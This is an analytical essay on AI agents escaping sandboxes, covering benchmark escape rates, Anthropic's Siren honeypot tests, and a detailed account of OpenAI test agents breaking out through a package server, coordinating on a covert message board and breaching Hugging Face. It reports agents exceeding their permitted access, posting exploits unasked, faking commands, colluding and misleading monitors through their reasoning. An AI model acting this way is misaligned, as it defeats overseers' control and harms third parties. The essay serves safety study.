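If each model has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.5%, or 50 times as high. Using different models for the two roles should lower the correlation, though models trained on similar data may still share some weaknesses.

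A human approver has different weaknesses from a model, but gets tired. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as requests mounted. Anthropic's automatic approver catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude oversteps and blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands. Its misses aren't independent; if they were, three harmful steps in a row would get through only 0.5% of the time. On the transcripts from the incidents, the same approver would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that attack looked like a normal exercise.

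Behavioural baselines are harder to set for an agent than for an employee. A coding agent may open 5,000 files in an hour whenever it searches a project, which would be unusual for an accountant. But the operator has a much fuller record of an agent than of any employee, often including the reasoning the agent wrote before each step.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a Claude model, over the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, though. The monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model hadn't remarked on the harm it had done. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning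 might catch more, but with more false alarms.

Slow attacks are even harder to spot. Chu describes an agent that reads a document during a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory, and weeks later the agent behaves differently in an unrelated session. Comparing the agent's behavior with a baseline might show nothing unusual on either day.

Deterrence is much less effective against agents than against employees. An employee who thinks about stealing data may fear losing a job or going to prison, but an agent has no career to protect, and switching off one copy doesn't discourage the next. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but that changes the model rather than threatening it. One advantage over punishing staff is that a successful correction reaches every copy.

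In the re-runs with Opus 4.7, a clear statement that access was forbidden changed the model's behaviour far more than evidence that its victim was real. This suggests that such statements can partly substitute for threats of punishment. They take little effort to write, and operators should include the permitted scope in every prompt. They offer little protection against a hijacked agent, because an attacker who can insert instructions can also insert a false permission. Threats of punishment can still deter the people involved, particularly an employee who misuses an agent under their own login.

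### Can vetting find an agentic insider?

An "agentic insider threat" is an agent that does harm through access it legitimately holds. Vetting such an agent means testing the model before deployment. In some ways this is better than a background check, because a tester can put the same model through thousands of tempting situations and repeat any in which it behaves suspiciously. A pessimistic view is that no such testing can detect an agentic insider, because nothing abnormal happens until the agent misuses its access.

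Chu's review of 116 papers gives this some support. None of the benchmarks in it covers attacks that develop across sessions, or threats within the model itself, which may stay inactive until triggered. This means that nobody has published such a test, but one could still be possible. One person classified all the papers, and the search excluded most red-team reports and vendors' advisories, where companies tend to describe their own tests.

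Anthropic's experience counts both for and against the pessimists. Its pre-release checks gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave as badly as it did. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Once it built one, the problem was easy to see. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

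Alignment tests before release had picked up a faint sign of the problem, but not how serious it was. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without those exercises scored slightly worse on the tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

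The claim that testing cannot work is therefore too strong, at least for recklessness of this kind. But hindsight helped the later success, since Anthropic knew which situation to recreate. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had also correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake, so nobody knows how many of those models would have held back on the real internet. The tests share this flaw, and it will be hard to remove.

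A deliberately hidden trigger is closer to what the pessimists describe. If a model misbehaves only when it reads one particular phrase, testers learn nothing about that behavior from 150 clean runs without the phrase. Prompt injection is similarly hard to test for, because the attacker may not write the instructions until the model is in use. Good test results are a reason to expect fewer incidents, but they don't justify giving the agent a password its task doesn't need.

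## How often do agents get out of containers when tested?

If a sandbox contains nothing worth misusing, an agent has to break out to do much damage. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, measures how often models escape when the sandbox has a known flaw. In the first round of tests, the best models escaped in about half their runs. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped in 84%, though with a much larger budget.

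### A container inside a virtual machine

To test escapes safely, Marchand and colleagues run each container inside a VM and put a file containing a secret string, the flag, on the VM's filesystem. A model that reads the flag has broken out of the container but is still inside the VM. The "host" in these results is a VM built for the test.

The model scores only if it submits the exact string, so false claims of success don't count. This check was useful because DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed runs.

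There are 18 tasks: four on orchestration software such as Kubernetes, eight on the container runtime (which starts containers and applies their settings), and six on the kernel. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Kind of flaw | Estimated time for a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | An obvious mistake in the settings, such as a sensitive host folder that the container can change | Under 10 minutes |
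| 2 | 3 | A well-known weakness that takes little searching to find | 10–30 minutes |
| 3 | 7 | A flaw that takes specific knowledge or several steps to exploit | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| 4 | 2 | A complicated known flaw that takes research | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 5 | 3 | A flaw in the kernel or container software that takes a deep understanding of the system | 1–2 hours |

The ratings are rough, as the overlapping times suggest. Two more experts rated the tasks independently. Any two of the three gave the same rating to only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, but their ratings never differed by more than two points.

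Ten of the tasks each use a publicly catalogued vulnerability, with catalogue numbers from 2016 to 2024. An up-to-date host would have fixes for these. The other eight depend on unsafe settings or excessive privileges, which patches don't change. All six of the easiest tasks are in this group.

Each model had 90 runs, five per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. The prompt described the model as a well-intentioned researcher working for a security company, with permission to do anything necessary to complete the challenge. It instructed the model to escape but didn't specify which flaw to use.

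### The first results

GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped 40% of the time at level 3 (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%) and never at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, in 16%.

These averages imply that Opus 4.5 escaped in every run at the two easiest levels. It escaped in 49% of all 90 runs, which is 44 escapes, and in 40% of the 35 runs at level 3, which is 14. The other 30 escapes must have come from the 30 runs at levels 1 and 2. An operator who makes one of these mistakes should expect a capable agent to find it if the agent looks.

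The zeros at levels 4 and 5 don't rule out escapes, because each model had only 25 runs there. By the calculation used earlier for clean records, 25 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 11%.

GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, although it was newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have accidentally weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also refused four of the 18 tasks at the start and used language that resembled a refusal in about 46% of its runs. Often it wouldn't continue without further authorisation. In 92% of its failures it stopped before reaching the token limit, whereas Opus 4.5 kept trying until it reached the limit. In an appendix, Marchand and colleagues attribute a large share of the affected GPT models' failures to such refusals, so GPT-5.2's score probably understates what it could do.

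### The update with Mythos Preview

Marchand and colleagues soon tested newer models on the same tasks and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries.

| Model | Token limit per run | Runs that escaped | Failed runs in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% | None |
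| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 32 |

The escape rates for the four newer models are calculated from their failure counts. Mythos Preview, for example, failed in 14 of 90 runs, so it escaped in 76, or 84%. GPT-5.4 Pro's rate may be slightly too low, because connection errors at OpenAI ended 11 of its runs.

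The update gives Opus 4.5's earlier result as 56%, not 49%, without explaining the difference. The new figure probably counts tasks solved at least once instead of successful runs. Opus 4.5 would reach 56% by solving 10 of the 18 tasks, such as all six of the easiest and four of the seven at level 3. If the 56% does count tasks, the fair comparisons between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview are 49% against 84% of runs, and 56% against 100% of tasks.

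The rise on SandboxEscapeBench was fast, though some of it presumably comes from the limit, which was 40 times higher. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months later. On Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises, models took about 18 months to get from roughly 10% to 82%.

Mythos Preview got out in every run where the sandbox kept working. In all 14 of its failures, it had made the sandbox stop responding by trying a destructive exploit, typically about a sixth of the way through the run. Across all the newer models, 18 of the 75 crashes took down the VM, and the other 57 took down only the container or the software that ran it.

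The number of tasks solved at least once applies when somebody restarts a crashed sandbox and lets the agent try again. If the operator stops at the first crash, the success rate per run is a better measure.

### Finding the flaw and using it

The hint experiment described earlier, in which the researchers named the flaw for the model, helps to separate these two skills. Let F be the chance that a model finds the flaw within its budget, and E the chance that it can exploit a flaw it knows about. Then

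Success without the hint = F × E

Success with the hint = E

F is the success rate without the hint divided by the success rate with it. The hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks in longer runs, so F was about one half. The hint helped GPT-5 little, which suggests that GPT-5 was already finding most of the flaws it could exploit.

Marchand and colleagues offer another explanation for GPT-5's result. Exploring without guidance may have taught it things about the container that helped it later, and the hint may have cut that exploration short. If so, the hint also affected E, and the division is no longer valid. Both explanations suggest that keeping a sandbox's details secret would slow some agents but not reliably stop them.

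Success also grew with the number of tokens, roughly as

Success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

where a and b depend on the model and the difficulty of the tasks. Going from 1 million tokens to 10 million adds about as much as going from 100,000 to 1 million did, but uses ten times as many tokens. In the longer runs, the newer models followed this pattern on easy tasks until they reached 100%. Their results on harder tasks levelled off, but crashes caused much of that, so the plateau may not be a limit on ability.

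A cap on tokens per run would stop some escapes but not others. For one flaw, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that exploiting it takes a minimum amount of work. For another, the number of tokens varied widely between successful runs, so an attacker with a fixed token budget might do better with several short runs.

### What the escape rates leave out

Every task had a planted flaw, so the escape rates don't measure how likely an agent is to get out of a sandbox that a competent operator has configured and patched.

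The rates also apply only to agents that nobody is monitoring. A monitor would catch some attempts, but it would have to act quickly, because most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages.

SandboxEscapeBench excluded escapes through the hypervisor, so it doesn't measure how often AI agents manage them. The 18 crashes that took down a VM don't show that any model could have broken out of one, because crashing a machine is much easier than controlling the software that runs it. Marchand and colleagues cite human researchers who got around microVM isolation in 2023 through operations that the microVM passes to the host.

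Anthropic's later test, Siren, included gVisor and full VMs, but every sandbox was deliberately weakened. Neither benchmark measures how often an agent escapes from a fully patched, correctly configured container, gVisor sandbox or microVM.

### Ability and inclination

In its summary of the benchmark, UK AISI writes that advanced models can reliably escape common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so". An agent at work has normally received no such prompt. The chance that it escapes has three parts:

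P(escape) = P(usable flaw) × P(agent tries, given the flaw) × P(success, given that it tries)

SandboxEscapeBench measures the third part, since every container had a flaw and every prompt included an instruction to escape. But GPT-5.2's refusals show that the second part is hard to remove completely.

Mythos Preview was also following instructions in its best-known escape. According to Futurism's report on the model's system card (Anthropic's account of its pre-release tests), a simulated user gave an early version of the model a sandbox and told it to try to escape. That version had weaker safeguards than later ones. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) adds that the model built what Anthropic called a "moderately sophisticated" exploit and reached the internet. The researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email.

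The model then posted details of the escape on public websites without being asked. Anthropic classes this as recklessness, its term for cases where a model appears to ignore stated or commonsense limits. The model had been told to escape, so the escape is evidence of its ability, and only the posts are evidence of its inclination. One incident isn't enough to estimate a rate for either, and a model that has just been told to break out may be more willing than usual to ignore other limits.

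Anthropic reported that Claude never deliberately tried to escape its test environment in the incidents during the company's own hacking exercises. But the internet connection was already open, so Claude had no need to escape, and the incidents don't settle whether agents are inclined to try.

### Siren

In November 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which tests whether agents leave a sandbox when nobody has told them to. Claude models worked on routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something left outside that would help them.

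Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, built from 26 sandboxes. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that each sandbox has a misconfiguration or a publicly known flaw that is easy to find. This limits how much differences in hacking skill affect the result. The bait is an important file, a credential or a service that imitates the internet, and some tasks are impossible without it.

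The prompts tempt the model to leave the sandbox without giving it permission. They may tell it to search thoroughly or stress that the job is urgent. Anthropic used Claude to write and test the prompts, and AI judges threw out any that were unrealistic or that authorised leaving. The test runs inside a second, hardened sandbox with no internet connection.

Anthropic records three things:

- whether the model looked at, or tried to access, anything outside the sandbox
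- whether it used the bait
- whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow, which Anthropic calls misaligned use

Four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was much lower, at 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case: a model reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, treating this as allowed by its task.

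Some news reports mixed up the measures. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), a Russian article, gives 0.6–1.6% as the share of cases in which the newest models tried to get out, which makes the models look far more cautious than they were. Misaligned use is the better measure of a model's judgement, but the 21–32% matters more to an operator with confidential files on the host, because an agent has already broken the boundary even if it only reads one of them.

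These rates don't estimate how often agents leave their sandboxes in ordinary use, as Anthropic says. Its researchers chose tempting scenarios and ran the models without the safeguards in its products. An operator also can't multiply these rates by the escape rates from SandboxEscapeBench, because a model may try an easy exit it notices but never start on a kernel exploit that would take two hours. Siren's published results cover only Anthropic's models, and other companies' models could behave quite differently.

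### Did the newer models suspect a test?

Anthropic can't fully explain why misaligned use fell so much. It had added training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but it doesn't think this is enough to explain Mythos 5.2's result. Mythos 5.2's use of the bait fell during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

The newer models may have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. According to Clubic, the four recent models raised this possibility in their reasoning in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic doesn't know whether suspicion made the models more careful or whether training produced both the suspicion and the care.

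O'Rahilly has said that in other Anthropic experiments Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it thought a situation was real. If that held here, Siren would overstate the problem. But when Anthropic re-ran its hacking incidents, clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did. So the evidence is mixed on whether a model that suspects a test is more or less likely to keep to its limits, and the answer may differ between models.

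### What reduced the attempts

Anthropic then added six rules and a description of the sandbox to the model's instructions. Among other things, the rules forbid the model from reading the host's files outside the workspace or using credentials unrelated to the task. They also tell it to stop and report if it needs access it doesn't have.

Giving the models the rules cut the rate of reaching outside by 68–96%. The recent models' rates fell to about 2% or less, but Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios. Since the reduction was at least 68%, Mythos 5 must have reached outside in at least roughly three-quarters of scenarios before it had the rules.

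In a separate test, a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Anthropic also tried a second tool that let a model check whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios, so plain rules worked at least as well for those models.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that combining the rules, the reporting tools and Claude Code's automatic approver cut misaligned use to zero for five of the six models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that these measures don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and patching it. The rules, like the statements of scope discussed earlier, also offer little protection against a hijacked agent.

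### Flaws that nobody planted

Marchand and colleagues accidentally found some evidence of how often real sandboxes contain flaws that an agent could use. While they were building the benchmark, models found four unintended ways out. Two of these used default logins, and in one of those two, the model recalled from its training that the VM software's default key was public and where to download it.

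The other two routes involved old kernels. Marchand and colleagues had chosen kernel versions with a particular bug, but those versions also contained other known bugs, which the models used instead. In one task, Opus 4.5 had a ready-made exploit for the intended bug in a shared folder, but it checked the kernel version and chose a different bug. The researchers closed all four routes. Even people who study escapes for a living had missed them, which suggests that other operators also leave routes they don't know about. But two of the four existed only because the test needed out-of-date kernels.

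Commercial products have such flaws too. In October 2026 the security startup AIR disclosed one that let code bypass the egress control, or outgoing traffic filter, of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) traces the flaw to how servers handle digital certificates, the files that prove a server's identity. Code in the sandbox could get an approved server to pass data on to an attacker's server. The sandbox never contacted the attacker directly, so the filter did not flag the traffic.

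Vercel had no patch when AIR published the flaw and told the researchers that it needed time to find one. AIR knew of no attack that had used the flaw but couldn't rule one out, and the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time. It could leak any secrets in the sandbox, but AIR didn't report that it gave access to the host. Human researchers found the flaw, so its discovery is weak evidence of whether an agent would have found it. AIR's co-founder therefore went somewhat beyond the evidence in arguing that even a standard hardened sandbox has flaws that would let a rogue agent escape.

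Pwn2Own, a hacking contest held in Berlin in 2026, gives a slightly broader sample. Rashidi reports that the contest included a category for coding agents for the first time. Contestants had to attack through something an agent would normally handle, such as a web page or a code repository, and the attack had to cross a security boundary. They demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and one attack on Codex needed only a single bug and won $40,000. The makers of Claude Code and Codex already knew about several of the flaws used against their products.

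## What happened when OpenAI's agents left their sandbox in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI reached the internet through an internal package server and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Along the way, they found and used previously unknown flaws in systems that had nothing to do with their assigned task. Each agent started with a shell inside OpenAI, but they had to gain a foothold at Hugging Face, so the incident is a rough natural experiment on how much a foothold helps an attacker.

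OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). All times below are in UTC.

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must build an exploit that retrieves a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Many of the tasks may be impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved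 198 of the 898 (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

### The boundaries at OpenAI

Each agent's commands ran in a separate container inside a virtual machine, and another set of controls limited outgoing connections. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet so the containers didn't have to contact outside sites themselves.

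Agents began misusing Artifactory months before the attack. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent needed a missing data file and left a note there on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without an exploit because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from these notes.

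On June 26, agents exploited another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They created accounts for themselves and installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. They kept control for about eight days, until their traffic overloaded Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on July 6, removed the shared credential from new jobs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

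The rebuilt server contained the agents for less than two days. At 00:06 on July 8, agents contacted an outside website through it, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined.

Next, on July 9, an agent gained root on the virtual machine around its container, and a second agent did the same that night without help from the first. Wijk and colleagues describe a related technique, in which agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another.

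When the second agent tried to connect directly to the internet from the VM, the outgoing network controls blocked it, even though it had root. These were outside controls, in the terms used earlier. The agent then got out by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory.

Other agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory since the day before, so no agent needed to break out of its container to do so. Every container could contact Artifactory, and Artifactory could contact the outside world, so its code was effectively part of the network boundary. Even a perfect hypervisor would have left that route open. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment.

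A more conventional escape followed on July 19. Agents running code in one of Artifactory's own containers found a recently published Linux kernel flaw in the machine beneath it. They adapted a public exploit to gain root on that machine, then took administrator control of its cluster. Standard severity scores underrate local flaws like this one on machines that run agents. The escape played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which was already over.

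### The message board

OpenAI's rebuild had wiped the earlier notes, but on July 8 agents found they could still create folders in Artifactory's cache and use the folder names as messages. Within six hours of the first message on the main board, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent with a large token budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task but would produce useful information for the rest.

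The board gave the agents what the benchmark agents described earlier lacked, a memory that lasted from one run to the next. It also changes the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has three steps and that any one agent has an independent 1% chance of working out each of them. An agent alone completes all three with a chance of one in a million, so among 1,000 separate agents

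P(at least one completes the attack) = 1 − (1 − 0.01³)^1000 ≈ 0.1%

If the agents share what they find, each step needs only one discoverer:

P(the group completes the attack) = (1 − 0.99^1000)³ ≈ 99.99%

The steps in a real attack are less independent than this, and sharing doesn't help agents if the attack needs a flaw that doesn't exist. But if containers isolate agents from the host and not from each other, an operator can face one large attacker instead of 1,000 small ones.

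The agents learned some of this behaviour in training. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task over one of the training runs that produced the model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But from reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the computed flags would have earned full marks. Hugging Face, which couldn't see the agents' reasoning, had inferred that they wanted to steal the test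 solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who saw the reasoning, judged that understanding the scorer was the stronger motive.

### What a foothold at Hugging Face cost

I argued earlier that an agent in a sandbox, unlike an outside attacker, has no machines of its own. These agents got one on July 9, when they took over a container that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was using for a similar benchmark. The customer's application required no login. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack that followed, published its account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the container as a launchpad from which the agents controlled the whole campaign. Modal confirmed that its own isolation held.

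The agents also needed a way to log in. At about 08:00 on July 9, one of them found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. At 09:41 the next day, another agent found 14 working credentials, which belonged to ordinary users and had leaked into a public dataset. These let the agents upload datasets, as any customer can, but didn't yet give them a foothold.

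The agents found two flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets. At 04:38 on July 11, a malicious dataset exploited the first flaw to make a server return the contents of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The second flaw let text in a dataset's configuration run as code. An agent gained a foothold by using it to run a command on a production server at 16:07, about 30 hours after the user credentials were found and 56 hours after they were first requested.

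The agents moved much faster from there. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time from foothold to root on the production machines at 4 hours and 53 minutes, which fits OpenAI's account of the same evening. For this step, the agents used Kubernetes permissions that the compromised worker could reach, not a kernel exploit. This is the same kind of weakness as the tokens that Kubernetes gives to every pod. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

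The agents ran code on 41 workers, gained root access on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the benchmarks.

### The two halves compared

| | At OpenAI, as insiders | At Hugging Face, as outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | A shell in a container and access to the package server | An internet connection |
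| Cost of the foothold | None | Leaked user credentials and a flaw in dataset processing |
| Time to the first important gain | About 3 hours from the earliest reviewed run to the internet | About 30 hours from finding credentials to running code |
| Root beyond the starting container | On a VM on July 9, and on a cluster machine on July 19 | On a production machine, about 5 hours after the foothold |
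| Main records | Transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and the message board | Hugging Face's logs, and logs recovered from the launchpad |
| Time until somebody stopped it | Almost 12 days after the first outside contact | About 46 hours after the first command |

Gaining a foothold was the slowest part of the Hugging Face attack and took a large share of the work. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts for the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed. The agents took 4,914 of them on July 9 and 10, before they had run any code at Hugging Face, and 7,677 on July 11, the day they first did. So between 28% and 71% of the recorded actions came before the foothold. The early actions include work on the launchpad, which an insider wouldn't have needed.

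No similar count exists for the OpenAI half, and the times in the table aren't directly comparable either. The three-hour figure understates how long the insiders needed, because agents had been practising on Artifactory since May. The 56-hour figure probably overstates how long the outsiders needed, since most agents were busy with other projects until July 11. The two companies' defences also differed.

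Even so, having to gain a foothold seems to have delayed the attack by a day or two, though it didn't prevent it. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A human intruder might have given up or moved to an easier target, but hundreds of agents could keep trying, and each failed attempt set them back little. One successful attack isn't enough to estimate f, the outsider's chance of gaining a foothold, but f must be higher for an attacker that can keep trying after thousands of failures.

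OpenAI had better records than Hugging Face, including the agents' own reasoning, which was often very explicit, but it was slower to act on them. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from its logs and from files, many of them encrypted, that it recovered on the launchpad. When it published its first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face still didn't know which model it was dealing with. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines.

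Hugging Face had an easier detection problem than OpenAI. Foreign code on its production servers was clearly wrong, whereas OpenAI had to find misbehaving agents among tens of thousands that it had told to hack something. Hugging Face was also lucky that around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped.

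### The signals OpenAI missed

| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still didn't recognise the board's significance in early July |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for open services on internal machines | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the board, and on-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
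| July 5 | Responders to the outage found unauthorised accounts and plugins on Artifactory, evidence of an administrator-level compromise | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing two days later |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by AI agents | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool detected unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identities | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

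The June 27 alert is the most troubling of these because responders correctly identified the test, the board and the use of Artifactory to reach other systems, but the run continued. Scanning for open services is normal in a hacking exercise, so the alert may have looked harmless.

By July 5 that explanation no longer held, because no test required agents to control OpenAI's own package server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and reported the vulnerability to JFrog. But OpenAI then gave similar agents a rebuilt version of the same server, and six days after the alert those agents were running code at Hugging Face.

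Between the alert at 12:03 on July 19 and the first shutdowns at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained root access to the cluster machine and created a new administrator account. A different internal model did some of this with a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache. The operator can normally end an agent's access by ending its job, but here the access remained after the jobs that had obtained it ended.

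OpenAI connected the two incidents only on July 20. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in.

In September, Reuters reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, had found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by May 13 and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times). OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used a leaked Hugging Face credential on May 13 to look for a file. Researchers told Reuters that the activity went further than that, but they saw no sign that it led to a breach.

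Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. It might have, but only if somebody had then been willing to stop the tests. OpenAI caught worse behaviour on June 27 and July 5 and continued testing.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The claim is based on several experiments done after the incident.

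The filters that OpenAI had switched off would probably have flagged the agents' high-risk output on ExploitGym. But the whole test consisted of writing exploits, so a filter that blocked all exploits would have ended it. Such a filter also wouldn't have distinguished an agent attacking its practice target from one attacking Hugging Face.

In a second, more informative experiment, OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often models compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. Running a model with the instructions and software of a finished product cut the rate more than 100-fold in preliminary tests. OpenAI's report attributes this to ChatGPT's setup in one place and to Codex's in another, and doesn't give the rate before the cut. Even a reduction that large might not be enough at this scale, because a hundredth of 700 attackers is still seven, and a single agent found both the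 leaked credentials and the first flaw at Hugging Face.

OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on some of the runs from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged, so the reviewer's practical value is hard to judge.

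OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This seems plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI had already received two alerts, so another might not have prevented the breach.

### What the outside reviewers could confirm

Wijk and colleagues confirmed the agents' behaviour using about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This coverage was enough to support findings about the number of agents involved, their division of labour and their motive. They also found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on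 the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the compromise went, because their agreement with OpenAI put both out of scope. They thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but didn't test this. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work doesn't confirm the report's claims about what the product safeguards would have caught.

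The reviewers describe several weaknesses in their evidence. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though it was one of the two models in the incident. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, apparently as small tests of the technique. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though the reviewers state that the removals didn't affect their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

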